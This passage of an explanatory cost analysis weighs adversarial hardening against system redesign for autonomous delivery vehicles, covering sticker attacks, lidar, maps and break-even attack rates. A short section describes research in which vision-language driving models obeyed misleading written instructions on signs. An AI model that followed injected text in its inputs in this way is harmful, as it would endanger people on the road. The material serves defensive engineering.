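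Gordon and Loeb also point out that the most vulnerable assets are not always the ones to protect. In their second family, spending has no effect when v is 1. A detector that almost any sticker can fool might be in this position, in which case the operator would do better to spend the money elsewhere.

The ceiling on spending depends on whose losses are counted. *Investing in Cybersecurity* describes an extension that includes other people's losses and sets the limit for society at 37% of the combined loss. In the earlier comparison, where the operator left suspensions and lost customers out of its estimate, accepting the risk cost the operator $200,000 a year and society $800,000. The ceilings are therefore about $74,000 for the operator and $294,000 for society.

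### Where the 37% rule fails

*Investing in Cybersecurity* reports that the mathematicians Marc Lelarge and Yuliy Baryshnikov extended the rule to many other breach functions, while Jan Willemson and Kjell Hausken showed that it can fail. Baryshnikov requires the breach function to be log-convex, which means that the proportion of the remaining risk removed by each extra dollar never increases. Both of Gordon and Loeb's families of breach functions meet this condition.

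Willemson constructed a function with diminishing returns for which the best amount to spend is half the expected loss. Under slightly weaker assumptions, he got the best amount close to the whole expected loss. In an example similar to the first function, spending x million dollars reduces an expected loss of $2 million to 2 × (1 − x/2)² million dollars. The next dollar then saves 2 × (1 − x/2) dollars, which equals one dollar when x is 1, so the operator should spend $1 million, or half the expected loss. Each dollar saves less than the last but removes a larger proportion of the remaining loss, so the curve is not log-convex.

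Hausken dropped the assumption that returns diminish from the first dollar. With an S-shaped curve, the first and last dollars spent achieve little, and those in between achieve a great deal.

Adversarial training may well have such a curve. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, small networks trained against a strong attack ended up giving the same answer for every image. Large networks trained against a one-step attack learned to resist it, but when larger changes to the image were permitted, they had no resistance to the stronger attack. An operator that buys a small amount of hardening and sees no improvement might wrongly conclude that buying more would be a waste.

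If the curve is S-shaped, an operator who follows the marginal rule can stop spending too soon. Pricing a few complete packages, including one large enough to work, and choosing the one with the lowest total of cost and remaining loss is safer. A redesign is often a single large purchase of this kind, so the 37% ceiling is no reason to reject one.

The model also has little evidence behind it. Gordon and Loeb derived it from economic concepts without using any data, according to *Gordon-Loeb Models*, a set of lecture slides from the CSU Cybersecurity Center. Nobody has measured a breach function for stickers on road signs. An operator could estimate two or three points on its own breach function by track-testing the detector after each round of hardening, which would be enough to show whether the returns are falling.

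### Do most firms need robust models?

Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies should not build a robust model now. They expect attacks on the average firm to be rare, and robust models to be expensive and less accurate. They think changes to the surrounding system usually reduce the risk for less money. They also cite a survey of 28 companies, only six of which were ready to assign staff to the work.

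The estimate that a robust model needs 100 to more than 1,000 times the computing of an ordinary one may be too high for some operators. Training with a ten-step search should take about eleven times as much computing as ordinary training for a network of the same size. If an ordinary training run costs $450, eleven times that is about $5,000, which fits the delivery operator's budget. A thousand times is $450,000, more than the first round of hardening saves in a year.

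Their low attack rates are judgements too. They sort attacks by type and by what the attacker knows, and assign each combination a value for p, such as "low" or "medium". They rate altering an input to fool a finished model as "realistic" for attackers with little or partial knowledge, and call a robust model an important defence in such cases. Stickers on signs are attacks of this type, but none of the eight cases they examine involves a vehicle.

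They also name organisations that should already worry, including governments, banks and companies whose models other firms build into their products. A supplier of sign detectors to several carmakers belongs in the last group. In the cases they describe, robust models helped most after a data theft or when customers had the software and could reverse-engineer it. A car on sale to the public at least partly fits the second case, although Wang and colleagues found no general method for reconstructing the models inside commercial cars.

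This advice also holds only for a limited time. Raff and colleagues warn that if a company improves only its ordinary security, adversarial attacks will eventually become the easiest way in, and they want robustness to be in the company's long-term plan at the very least. For example, when an operator secures its update servers and depots, adversarial stickers become relatively more attractive to anyone who wants to stop its vehicles.

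It helps to know in advance what attack rate would change the decision. For the delivery operator, the first round of hardening costs $60,000 and halves the number of successful attacks. If it loses no clean accuracy, it pays for itself at ten encounters a year, which at a 6.67% success rate would otherwise lead to two successful attacks every three years. The operator's assumed 60 encounters a year are well above that. A firm with similar costs that expects one or two encounters a year should not buy the hardening yet, and should revisit the estimate when attacks get cheaper or its fleet grows.

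## What redesign can change, and what it costs

A redesign can be as small as one new rule in the planning software or as large as a new sensor on every vehicle. Raff and colleagues favour such measures partly because an operator can judge their effect with more certainty. They admit that the measures can inconvenience users or make extra work for engineers.

The delivery operator's costs are again invented. If each vehicle passes 20 stop signs a day and two vehicles pass each sign, the operator's routes have 50,000 stop signs.

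### Limiting what a wrong answer can do

The cheapest redesign keeps the same sensors and model but changes how the machine uses the model's output. For example, the planning software could slow the vehicle down in response to a speed limit sign, but never exceed the usual limit for that type of road. If stickers make a stop sign look like Speed Limit 45 on a 25 mph street, the vehicle stays at 25 mph. It still drives into the junction, so the rule makes a crash less severe but doesn't prevent it. Engineering and testing might cost $50,000, or $10,000 a year over five years, with no cost per vehicle. The drawback is that the vehicle will sometimes drive slower than necessary on roads where the real limit is higher than usual.

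Raff and colleagues also suggest limiting how long an attack stays useful. Attacks take time to prepare, so if the operator retrains the model every quarter, an attack may stop working before it is used. The researchers cite tests in which attackers with imperfect knowledge of a model succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attackers with full knowledge. But some sticker patterns work on more than one model, so old ones may well still fool a retrained detector. The operator would also have to test the model four times a year. In the delivery operator's hardening budget, the track tests and the check for lost accuracy cost $30,000 per release, so three more releases would add $90,000, more than the whole original budget.

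Another of their measures is to audit a random sample of the model's answers. This gives an upper bound on how common attacks are, though it stops none by itself. If a check of n random inputs finds no attack, the share of attacked inputs is below about 3 ÷ n at 95% confidence. An office that carefully checks 3,000 face matches and finds no fraud can conclude that fewer than one in 1,000 are fraudulent. The delivery operator would have to check 1.5 million approaches to stop signs to rule out more than 60 encounters with attacks a year. At ten seconds each, that would take over 4,000 hours.

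### Rules and human review

Raff and colleagues recommend adding hand-written rules, chosen so that fooling the model doesn't help an attacker get past the rule. For example, a delivery vehicle could stop at a painted stop line even when it detects no sign. Stickers on the sign don't change the line, so an attacker has to alter both. The rule doesn't work where the line is missing or covered by snow, and it might cost $30,000 a year to develop and maintain.

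Another recommendation is to restrict who can submit inputs to a model, for instance by requiring a credit card or an access key. That can work well for an online service, but it doesn't protect a delivery vehicle, because anyone can walk up to a stop sign and alter it.

The most expensive of their eight cases happened at a government tax office in China, which used face recognition to check the identity of people submitting invoices. Fraudsters stole people's photographs and used deepfakes to make the faces respond as a live person would. They billed the government under the stolen identities and obtained $77 million. Raff and colleagues think fingerprints would have made this much harder, but they would have preferred people to register in person and receive a cryptographic key, a secret code that proves who is submitting an invoice.

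The key would probably have stopped this fraud, because nobody can copy a key from a photograph. An office can also cancel a stolen key, which it cannot do with a face. Fingerprints seem weaker, since another model has to recognise them and people leave them on what they touch. Neither measure would stop a fraudster who registers in person on behalf of a sham company.

The office would have had to decide whether to buy the key without knowing that the fraud would happen, so the decision depended on how likely a fraud was as well as how large the loss would be. Suppose the office had a million users and registering each one cost $20. Spending $20 million in total to prevent a $77 million fraud would have been worthwhile only if the chance of such a fraud was above about 26%.

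In one of the two other cases that involve sensors, researchers stuck a pattern printed on paper to a hat, which stopped a face recognition system from identifying the wearer. Raff and colleagues suggest cropping the pattern out of the image, varying the system's threshold for a match, or having a person do the cropping. At a staffed gate, a guard can ask people to take off their hats. A camera that nobody watches would depend on automatic cropping or a varying threshold, and an attacker could adapt to those.

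In the other case, researchers played a sound while someone spoke, and a voice recognition system accepted the speaker as another person. The attack appeared to need a room of known size and a fixed distance to the microphone. Raff and colleagues suggest accepting calls only from registered phones. An attacker would then also have to steal or imitate a phone, which is a real obstacle for a stranger but a smaller one for a relative.

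Raff and colleagues did not test these fixes, so their claim that redesign would largely have been enough is a judgement. They also describe a case where redesign offered little. Attackers could study Cylance's antivirus product on their own computers, find text that it treated as a sign of a harmless program, and add that text to malicious files. Raff and colleagues consider robust machine learning one of the few workable answers in that case.

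Human review works when alarms are rare and the machine can wait, as in a tax office that can hold a suspicious invoice for a day. But PhySense, the run-time check that Yu and colleagues tested, would raise about 50 false alarms per vehicle per day under the traffic assumed earlier, or 250,000 for the delivery fleet. At 30 seconds each, reviewing them would take about 2,100 hours a day, or 260 full-time staff, and cost $15.6 million a year at $25 an hour. The reviews would also come too late, because a vehicle at 25 mph covers the last 30 metres to a stop sign in under three seconds.

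### Staying away from risky places

An operator can also keep its machines out of conditions where attacks are most likely or most harmful. Infrared attacks work best in the dark, so delivering only by day would prevent many of them. But if each vehicle earns $100 a day after running costs, and night deliveries bring in 10% of that, the operator would give up $15 million a year to avoid part of a $720,000 loss.

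A narrower limit is far cheaper. Suppose the operator routes its vehicles around the 50 junctions where a missed stop sign would be most dangerous. If this diverts two vehicles a day at each junction, the fleet makes 30,000 detours a year. At a minute each, they take 500 hours of driving, worth about $6,000. Choosing the junctions and keeping the list current might cost another $40,000 in staff time.

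Routing vehicles away from certain junctions protects them from every kind of attack there, including a bag over the sign. It helps only if the operator chooses the right junctions. An attacker who sees the vehicles avoiding a street can move to the next one, though a crash there may do less damage.

### Taking facts from a map

A vehicle that stops wherever its map shows a stop sign defeats attacks on permanent stop signs, but this doesn't help against fake signs if the vehicle also stops for signs that only its camera detects.

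The delivery operator's redesign cost $250,000 a year in the earlier comparison, or $50 per vehicle. Surveying the signs and changing the software might cost $500,000, or $100,000 a year over five years. The other $150,000 a year, or $3 per sign, would pay for finding changes, updating the map and testing each release.

Without this upkeep, the map would soon be more dangerous than the attacks. Suppose road authorities put up 250 new stop signs a year on the operator's routes, and each takes ten days to reach the map. If two vehicles approach each sign a day, the fleet makes 5,000 approaches a year to unmapped signs, more than 80 times the number of attack encounters. Vehicles that relied on the map alone would drive past these signs without stopping. The camera therefore has to keep reading signs. The operator has to keep paying for the detector, so counting its whole budget as a saving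 would overestimate what the redesign is worth.

Removing a sign from the map late does less harm. If authorities take down 250 signs a year and the map shows each one for ten days after its removal, the vehicles make 5,000 unnecessary stops a year, about one per vehicle.

Updating the map automatically from the fleet's own cameras would make it cheaper, but could also make the effect of a successful attack permanent. If stickers cause ten vehicles in a row to miss a stop sign at a junction, software that relies on the cameras may delete the sign from the map. The next vehicle then can't detect the sign with its camera or find it on the map. A fake sign that several vehicles detect could also be added to the map. A person should confirm every deletion, which would take little time with 250 genuine removals a year.

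Someone who gets into the system that distributes the map could delete thousands of signs at once, whereas a sticker affects one. A digital signature lets each vehicle check that the file came from the operator and that nobody has changed it since. This protects against tampering on the way to the vehicle, but not against an employee who enters the wrong data or an intruder who changes the file before the operator signs it.

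Road authorities could go further and fit signs with transmitters that broadcast digitally signed messages. A vehicle would stop because of the message, so stickers on the sign would not affect it. The message has to include the sign's position and the time, or an attacker could record it at one junction and replay it at another. At $500 per sign, transmitters for the operator's routes would cost $25 million. No delivery company would pay that alone, and none has the right to alter public signs. Signed messages are more practical in a warehouse, where one company owns both the signs and the robots.

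### The price of a second sensor

Lidar used to be too expensive for most cars, but prices have fallen sharply. The Chinese manufacturer Hesai shipped 628,275 lidars in the second quarter of 2026 (Hesai, 2026). Dividing its product revenue by that number gives about 1,370 yuan ($200) per lidar, down from about 1,990 yuan a year earlier. This average covers lidars for both cars and robots, and includes a little revenue from other products. The investment research firm Dolphin Research estimated that the price of Hesai's ATX car lidar would fall from about $200 in 2025 to $150 in 2026. It also estimated that versions for big customers such as BYD and Geely cost about 800 yuan ($118). Ordinary car radars have usually been cheaper than lidars.

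Li Auto now offers up to four Hesai lidars on a car in the 250,000-yuan class. At the average price, four would cost about 5,500 yuan, or 2% of the car's price.

For an operator with vehicles already on the road, the device is only part of the cost. Suppose a lidar costs the delivery operator $200, installing and calibrating it costs $700, and taking the vehicle out of service for a day costs $100. The retrofit then costs $1,000 per vehicle, or $5 million for the fleet. Spread over five years, that is $1 million a year, plus perhaps $200,000 a year for the software that combines the sensors. If factory installation costs $100, the same lidar adds $300 to the cost of a new vehicle.

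Carmakers disagree about whether the extra sensors are worth having. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues describe how Tesla deliberately leaves out lidar and radar and relies on several cameras and deep learning. Mercedes-Benz has chosen Hesai lidars for models with Level 3 autonomy, in which the car drives itself under some conditions and the driver must take over when asked. Hesai, which has an interest in selling lidars, attributes demand to the need for reliable 3D sensing. None of these accounts mentions stickers or posters as a reason. A lidar fitted for other purposes may therefore give the buyer some untested protection against attacks.

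Lidar's weakness at reading signs matters more for the delivery operator. Lidar measures shape and reflected brightness, so it might recognise an eight-sided plate on a post, but it can't reliably read the text on it. Radar is even less useful for signs. The second sensor is much better at detecting solid objects. Lidar can measure that a poster of a pedestrian is flat, and a patch that hides a parked car from the camera doesn't change the car's shape. An operator worried about collisions with cars and people therefore gets far more for its $1,000 than one worried about stop signs.

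### One object that fools both sensors

How the vehicle combines its sensors determines which attacks become harder. Suppose an attacker can fool the camera 10% of the time and the lidar 10% of the time, and the two are independent. The chances of a successful attack are then:

| The vehicle brakes when | Hiding attack | Appearing attack |
|---|---|---|
| Either sensor reports an obstacle | 1% | 19% |
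| Both sensors report an obstacle | 19% | 1% |

With one sensor, either kind of attack would have had a 10% chance of succeeding. Adding the lidar makes one kind ten times less likely to succeed and the other nearly twice as likely. An operator that most wants to avoid hitting somebody would choose the first rule and accept more needless braking.

The 1% depends on independence, and treating a second sensor as independent is a common mistake. The correct formula for a hiding attack under the first rule is

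chance of fooling both = chance of fooling the camera × chance of fooling the lidar when the camera is already fooled.

A sticker has no effect on a lidar, so a sticker that fools the camera is unlikely to fool the lidar too. But both sensors respond to an object's shape, and an attacker can design a shape that fools both. If the object fools the lidar in 80% of the cases where it fools the camera, the chance of fooling both is 8% instead of 1%. The operator would then expect about five successful attacks in 60 encounters, rather than fewer than one.

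*Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes objects of this kind, such as traffic cones with slightly altered shapes, that software combining camera and lidar data failed to detect. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against such software in open-source driving systems, and in a driving simulator the car hit the object every time. The researchers also 3D-printed objects and recorded them with real sensors, but did not drive a full-size car at them on a road. The objects are harder to make than a sticker, and the attackers knew the software they were attacking. An operator that keeps its software secret is probably safer than the 90% suggests, but it still cannot use the figure that assumes the sensors fail independently.

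An attacker can also target lidar alone by firing laser pulses timed to look like reflections, so that the software detects an obstacle where there is none. In 2019, Cao, Xiao and colleagues used laboratory measurements and recorded road data to make Baidu's Apollo driving software detect a false obstacle in about 75% of attempts. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues say that industry practice for detecting and limiting attacks on lidar and radar is relatively mature. They are more worried about camera models, but they also warn that combining sensors can amplify an attack, for instance when the software gives more weight to the wrong sensor. RAND's researchers reached a similar conclusion about simple votes between sensors.

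Before paying for lidar as a second sensor, an operator should ask for tests with objects designed to fool both sensors, because almost any lidar will look like an excellent defence if it is tested only against stickers.

### Driving models that obey text

Replacing the perception model can also introduce a new weakness. Some newer planning systems use vision-language models, which process images and text together and can draw on general knowledge about a scene. Such a model might use that knowledge to recognize a stop sign covered in stickers, but it might also follow instructions that someone has written on a piece of cardboard.

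*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested signs with misleading instructions on models that controlled simulated drones and cars, and a small physical robotic vehicle. The models followed the signs in most trials. An ordinary sign detector would have ignored them, because it can only report the types of sign it has learned. The attack needs little equipment, although finding wording that works takes some effort.

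Engineers can limit the damage with the cheap measures described earlier. If the planning software accepts only a fixed list of signs, and no text can make the vehicle go faster or ignore a red light, an instruction written on cardboard has much less effect. But the operator also loses part of the flexibility they bought the model for.

### Doing without the perception step

A fooled sensor cannot cause a wrong decision if the decision does not depend on perception. For a door that uses face recognition, removing that dependence may mean going back to access cards. Cards cost a few dollars each, and people can lose or lend them. Requiring both a card and a face match keeps some of the benefit of each.

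The delivery operator could have its vehicles stop at every junction, whether or not there is a sign. The road map they use for navigation already shows the junctions. Stickers on stop signs would then have no effect at junctions, and the software change is fairly simple. But if each vehicle makes 30 extra stops a day and loses ten seconds at each, the fleet loses 125,000 hours a year. If a vehicle earns $100 in an eight-hour day, the lost time costs about $1.6 million a year. Frequent stops would also annoy other drivers and might cause more rear-end collisions.

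The vehicles would still need cameras or lidar to see cross traffic and pedestrians, so this removes one use of perception and leaves the others. The options for this operator compare as follows:

| Redesign | Attacks it mainly stops | Yearly cost | Cost in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never speed up because of a sign | Stop signs misread as high speed limits, in part | $10,000 | Some slow driving |
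| Stop at painted lines | Hidden or misread signs, where there is a line | $30,000 | A few needless stops |
| Avoid 50 junctions | All attacks at those junctions | $40,000 | $6,000 of driving time |
| Map of stop signs | Hidden or misread permanent signs | $250,000 | About one needless stop per vehicle |
| Lidar retrofit | Posters, and patches on cars or people | $1.2 million | One day off the road, included in the cost |
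| Stop at every junction | Hidden or misread signs at junctions | Small | $1.6 million of driving time |

The lidar costs nearly five times as much as the map and protects less against attacks on stop signs, so this operator would make a poor choice if it ranked redesigns by how advanced they are. An operator whose vehicles mostly drive among parked cars and pedestrians could reasonably rank the lidar above the map.

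### Building it in or adding it later

There is no well-documented case of a carmaker retrofitting cars against altered signs. The closest comparison is a series of car thefts in the United States. The thefts had nothing to do with perception, but they show what can happen when a carmaker leaves out a protection and has to add it to millions of vehicles later.

An engine immobiliser stops a car from starting unless it detects an electronic code in the owner's key. In 2015, immobilisers were standard on 26% of Hyundai and Kia model series in the US, compared with 96% of other makers' series, according to the Highway Loss Data Institute's *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses* (2025). The same models had immobilisers in Canada and Europe, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Settlement with Hyundai and Kia* (2025).

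From 2021, videos on social media showed how to steal some Hyundais and Kias with a screwdriver and a USB cable. Thefts of the two makes in Minneapolis, Saint Paul and their suburbs rose from 384 in 2021 to 3,293 in 2022, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison leads multistate settlement with Hyundai and Kia* (2025). The weakness had been in the cars for up to ten years, and thefts rose so fast because people learned how easy the attack was.

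The makers first tried a free software update, which they began offering in February 2023 for almost 4 million Hyundais and 4.5 million Kias, according to Automotive Dive. If the driver locks the doors with the key fob, an updated car will start only with a key in the ignition. Updated cars also get a window sticker to warn thieves.

The Highway Loss Data Institute compared insurance claims for updated and non-updated cars in 2023 and 2024, allowing for differences in model, location and driver. Updated cars had 46% fewer theft claims and 52% fewer whole-car theft claims. They also had 50% more vandalism claims, possibly because thieves broke in, failed to start the car and left it damaged. According to Motor1, insurers suing the makers said repairs after such an attempt often cost over $3,000. The owner can therefore still bear a large part of the cost of an attack even when the defence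 makes it fail.

The measured benefit was larger at first. In the Highway Loss Data Institute's initial results, updated Hyundais had 55% fewer theft claims and updated Kias 51% fewer. The gap narrowed partly because thefts of non-updated cars were also falling. The institute thinks the update and greater awareness may have discouraged thieves from trying either kind of car. This is some evidence for the deterrence that simple loss estimates leave out, though stealing these cars may also have been going out of fashion.

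By December 2024, 41% of the eligible Hyundais and 40% of the eligible Kias had the update, although the total may include cars no longer on the road. A 46% reduction in thefts among two-fifths of the cars lowers thefts across the whole group by only about 18%. A plan that assumed every eligible car would get the update would overstate its direct effect by a factor of two and a half.

The states alleged that thieves could bypass the update and often did. Dura (2025), in *Hyundai and Kia on the hook for $500 million-plus*, reports that one owner said thieves had taken his car nine times, seven of them after a software fix. Before the December 2025 settlement with more than 30 states, the makers had offered a hardware fix only for the roughly 20% of cars that could not take the update. This fix is a zinc-reinforced sleeve that stops thieves from breaking open the ignition lock. In the settlement,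 the makers agreed to offer the sleeve free for all eligible cars and to fit immobilisers to every new car they sell in the US. Owners have a year from the date of their notice to get the sleeve, with repairs running into early 2027.

Hyundai and Kia estimate that the sleeves could cost more than $500 million. Dura reports that about 9 million eligible cars were sold, which would put the cost at about $56 per car. The Autopian reports that more than 4 million cars will get a sleeve, which would put it closer to $125. In 2023 the makers also settled a lawsuit by owners for an amount that "could be valued at $200 million", according to Fortune's *Kia and Hyundai customers will split a $200 million settlement* (2023). The 2025 settlement adds as much as $4.5 million for owners and $4.5 million for the states' costs. The cities' lawsuits were still pending in December 2025, according to Columbia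 Gorge News.

Fitting immobilisers in the factory might not have been much cheaper per car. *The engine immobiliser*, a peer-reviewed study of the EU rule that made them compulsory, gives a cost of €50 per car. For 9 million cars, that is €450 million, about as much as the sleeves cost. Hyundai and Kia's price may have differed from the European one, but the figure suggests that waiting was expensive mainly for other reasons. The makers paid for lawsuits and software as well as the sleeves, and owners and insurers paid for years of thefts that immobilisers would have prevented. Motor1 reports an estimated cost of up to $600 million to the insurance industry alone. People also died in crashes involving stolen cars.

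The EU study estimates that immobilisers reduced car theft by 40%, even after accounting for thieves who switched to cars without one. Preventing one theft took 34 immobilisers, which cost €1,700 in total. Every new car had to have one, so owners did not need to make an appointment to be protected.

Kia pointed to its work with law enforcement and to the role of social media in encouraging theft, and both makers said the settlement was one of several measures they had taken. An immobiliser protects against thieves whether or not they have seen a video, so the makers did not need to predict the videos, which nobody could have done exactly.

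Unlike Hyundai and Kia, the delivery operator owns its vehicles, so it can update all of them without persuading anyone. A new rule or map could reach the whole fleet overnight, but a lidar has to be fitted to each vehicle. If the operator's workshops can handle 20 vehicles a day, 5,000 retrofits will take 250 working days, and the last vehicle will get its lidar almost a year after the first.

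## Calculating when redesign is cheaper

The yearly redesign costs above are each up-front cost divided by five. This is accurate enough for a rough ranking, but it treats $5 million paid today as equivalent to $1 million a year for five years. Life-cycle costing corrects for this. The *Life Cycle Costing Manual for the Federal Energy Management Program* (Kneifel and Webb, 2025) explains the method for US agencies choosing between designs for federal buildings. An option's life-cycle cost is the total cost of owning, running, maintaining and disposing of it over a set period, with later payments converted to their value today.

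### One total for each option

For a defence against attacks, the total is

total cost = up-front cost + annuity factor × (upkeep + residual loss).

The annuity factor converts a yearly payment into a single sum today. At a discount rate of 8%, $1 due in a year costs 93 cents now, because 93 cents invested at 8% grows to $1 by then. In the same way, $1 due in five years costs 68 cents. Adding up the values for $1 paid at the end of each of the five years gives 0.926 + 0.857 + 0.794 + 0.735 + 0.681, or 3.993. For any discount rate d and number of years n, the sum is

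annuity factor = (1 − (1 + d)⁻ⁿ) ÷ d.

A bill of $1 million a year for five years is therefore equivalent to $3.99 million today.

A private company's discount rate is normally the lowest return it would accept on an investment of similar risk and length. The operator has to use the same rate for every option and treat inflation consistently. If it estimates future costs in today's prices, as the example below does, the discount rate must also exclude inflation.

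### The break-even attack rate

Redesign usually costs more up front than hardening and leaves less residual loss. Setting its total below hardening's and rearranging gives the number of encounters a year, N, above which redesign is cheaper:

N > (ΔC ÷ A + ΔM) ÷ (L × Δs).

ΔC is the extra up-front cost of redesign over hardening, A is the annuity factor, and ΔM is the extra yearly upkeep. L is the cost of a successful attack, and Δs is the attack success rate with hardening minus the rate with redesign. The first bracket is the operator's extra yearly cost from redesign, and the second is the extra loss redesign avoids per encounter. The same formula compares hardening with accepting the risk.

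If attacks succeed as often against the redesigned machine as against the hardened one, Δs is zero, and no attack rate can justify a more expensive redesign.

### An example with 5,000 vehicles

Suppose that people stick patches on parked cars to hide them from the delivery vehicles' cameras. The operator can retrain its detector, or it can retrofit every vehicle with a lidar for $1,000. These figures are all invented:

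| | Accept the risk | Harden | Redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up-front cost | $0 | $0.5 million | $5 million |
| Yearly upkeep | $0 | $0.3 million | $0.3 million |
| Successful attacks per encounter | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| Residual loss per encounter | $50,000 | $25,000 | $5,000 |

Each successful attack costs $500,000. This is more than the $180,000 assumed for a missed stop sign, because a junction is often empty but a hidden parked car is always in the way. The vehicles have five years of service left, and the discount rate is 8%.

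With 40 encounters a year, hardening leaves a yearly loss of 40 × $25,000, or $1 million. Upkeep brings this to $1.3 million, which is worth $5.19 million over five years, and the up-front cost makes the total $5.69 million. The totals at four attack rates, in millions of dollars, are:

| Encounters per year | Accept the risk | Harden | Redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.00 | 2.70 | 6.40 |
| 40 | 7.99 | 5.69 | 7.00 |
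| 60 | 11.98 | 7.69 | 7.40 |
| 100 | 19.96 | 11.68 | 8.19 |

Accepting the risk is cheapest below about 17 encounters a year, hardening from 17 to 56, and redesign above 56.

An operator that compares the lidar redesign only with doing nothing would get a much lower threshold. Redesign costs less than accepting the risk from about 35 encounters a year. At 40 encounters it saves almost $1 million, but hardening costs $1.31 million less than redesign.

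Combining retraining with the retrofit is rarely worthwhile at these prices. If retraining also halved the few attacks that still succeed after the retrofit, it would save $2,500 per encounter. It would cost about $425,000 a year, so it would need 170 encounters a year to pay for itself.

The thresholds are inversely proportional to the cost of a successful attack. If that cost is $180,000 instead of $500,000, the operator should accept the risk up to 47 encounters a year and redesign only above about 157.

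The discount rate matters less. At 3%, the lowest real rate that US rules allow for federal energy projects, redesign is cheaper above 49 encounters. At 15%, it is cheaper above 67. A higher rate favours hardening because more of its cost comes later.

Fleet size also affects the choice. With 1,000 vehicles and the other costs unchanged, the retrofit would cost $1 million up front. Hardening would then never be the cheapest option, and redesign would be cheapest above about 12 encounters a year.

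### When upkeep rises

Hardening's upkeep is probably the least certain cost in the example, since it grows as attackers find new methods and engineers have more old attacks to retest. At 40 encounters a year, redesign becomes cheaper once this upkeep passes about $0.63 million a year, roughly double the assumed figure. If upkeep is $0.8 million a year, hardening totals $7.69 million, while redesign is still $7.00 million.

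Upkeep that starts low can exceed this threshold without anyone noticing. Suppose it costs $0.3 million in the first year and rises by $0.2 million each year, reaching $1.1 million in the fifth. After discounting, the five payments are equivalent to a constant $0.67 million a year. Hardening then costs $7.17 million in total, slightly more than redesign, although its first-year budget is the same as before.

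The cost of hardening also includes mistakes on clean images. If the retrained detector misses ordinary parked cars slightly more often and causes one extra $500,000 crash a year, the yearly cost of hardening rises from $0.3 million to $0.8 million, and redesign becomes the cheaper option.

### Before and after the vehicles are built

Suppose the operator had chosen lidar while still designing the vehicles, when it would have cost $300 per vehicle instead of $1,000. The up-front cost falls from $5 million to $1.5 million, and the total at 40 encounters falls from $7.00 million to $3.50 million. Hardening is then never the cheapest option. Below about 15 encounters a year the operator should accept the risk, and above that it should redesign.

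At 40 encounters a year, redesign is cheaper than hardening at any price below about $740 per vehicle, so the price doesn't have to fall to $300 to change the decision. Below about $370, hardening isn't the best choice at any attack rate.

Whether a design change really costs three times as much after production depends on the change. Stecklein, Dabney and colleagues (2004), in *Error Cost Escalation Through the Project Life Cycle*, estimated how the cost of correcting a mistake in a system's requirements grows. They took the cost of correcting it while engineers are still writing the requirements as one unit:

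| Phase in which engineers correct the mistake | Relative cost |
|---|---|
| Requirements | 1 |
| Design | 3–8 |
| Manufacturing | 7–16 |
| Integration and testing | 21–78 |
| Operation | 29 to more than 1,500 |

Even the smallest increase from design to operation, from 8 units to 29, is slightly steeper than the increase from $300 to $1,000. But the estimates are for projects such as large spacecraft, military aircraft and small communications satellites, and one of the three methods used a hypothetical project. Late changes are much easier on a delivery van because it can drive to a workshop.

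For software alone, waiting may add little to the cost of a fix. Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, examined 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014 and found no consistent or substantial rise in the effort needed to fix problems later. A typical requirements mistake took 13 minutes to resolve in a requirements review and 24 minutes in system testing, a difference that was not statistically significant. They also traced nearly every reference for the belief that late fixes are far more expensive to one 1981 book or its related works.

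Menzies and colleagues studied mostly small projects, with a median length of 61 days, and their records stop at testing, so they have no data on changing a product that customers already use. Their result suggests that the operator can postpone a new planning rule without much penalty, provided it can update the fleet remotely. It does not support the same conclusion about lidars, where most of the extra cost is workshop time.

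Some late hardware fixes are cheap too. The sleeves for Hyundais and Kias would cost about $70 each if the $500 million estimate covers the 7.1 million eligible cars reported in Fox Business' *Hyundai, Kia to spend millions fixing anti-theft technology*. An operator should get its own quotes for factory and workshop fixes before assuming a ratio between the two costs.

A retrofit also becomes harder to justify as the vehicles age. With two years of service left instead of five, the annuity factor is 1.78. Hardening is then the cheapest option from 23 to 126 encounters a year, because two years is too short to recover the cost of the lidars at those rates.

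### Why redesign can exceed the 37% ceiling

At 40 encounters a year, accepting the risk costs the operator $2 million a year. The Gordon-Loeb ceiling of 37% would limit security spending to $0.74 million a year. The redesign costs $1.55 million a year, more than twice the ceiling. That includes upkeep and $1.25 million a year for the retrofit's up-front cost, spread over five years at 8%. But the redesign avoids $1.8 million a year in losses, so it is still better than accepting the risk.

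Hardening is better again at that attack rate. But at 60 encounters a year, redesign is the cheapest of the three options even though it exceeds the rule's ceiling, which is then $1.10 million. An operator that kept to the ceiling would reject its best option at any rate from 56 to about 84 encounters a year.

The ceiling assumes smoothly diminishing returns, as *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) sets out, but real purchases often don't work like this. For example, a firm gets no protection from a lidar unless it can pay the full price. *Cyber-Security Investment in the Context of Disruptive Technologies* (2021) argues that firms often have to buy new security technology in discrete steps, which make the returns curve jump.

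The operator could retrofit only part of the fleet, but that would not produce diminishing returns either. If all vehicles are equally likely to meet an attack, the last lidar avoids as much loss as the first, and the expected loss falls in a straight line. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) expresses log-convexity, the condition behind the 37% rule, as

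S × S″ ÷ (S′)² ≥ 1,

where S is the breach probability, S′ its slope and S″ the rate at which the slope changes. A straight line has a constant slope, so S″ is zero and the line fails the test.

If attacks are concentrated in a few places, a partial retrofit can be the best choice. Suppose 1,000 of the vehicles work in districts where the fleet has 30 of its 40 encounters. Fitting lidars to only those vehicles costs $1 million. Adding the full $0.3 million of upkeep and the remaining losses from both fitted and unfitted vehicles brings the total to $4.79 million, about $0.9 million less than hardening. This works only while attackers stay in those districts and the operator keeps the fitted vehicles there.

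### Mistakes that change the answer

Several common mistakes can shift the break-even rate well away from 56 encounters a year, and most of them show in the budget.

**Counting past spending** is a mistake that usually appears as a line for money spent to date. Suppose the operator has already spent $2 million on retraining and adds it to hardening's total at 40 encounters. Hardening then seems to cost $7.69 million, so redesign looks $0.69 million cheaper, even though it would cost $1.31 million more from now on. Kneifel and Webb exclude past costs, and excluding them can also favour the existing system. For example, if the operator has already paid hardening's $0.5 million up-front cost, only upkeep and residual loss remain, and the break-even rate for redesign rises to 63 encounters.

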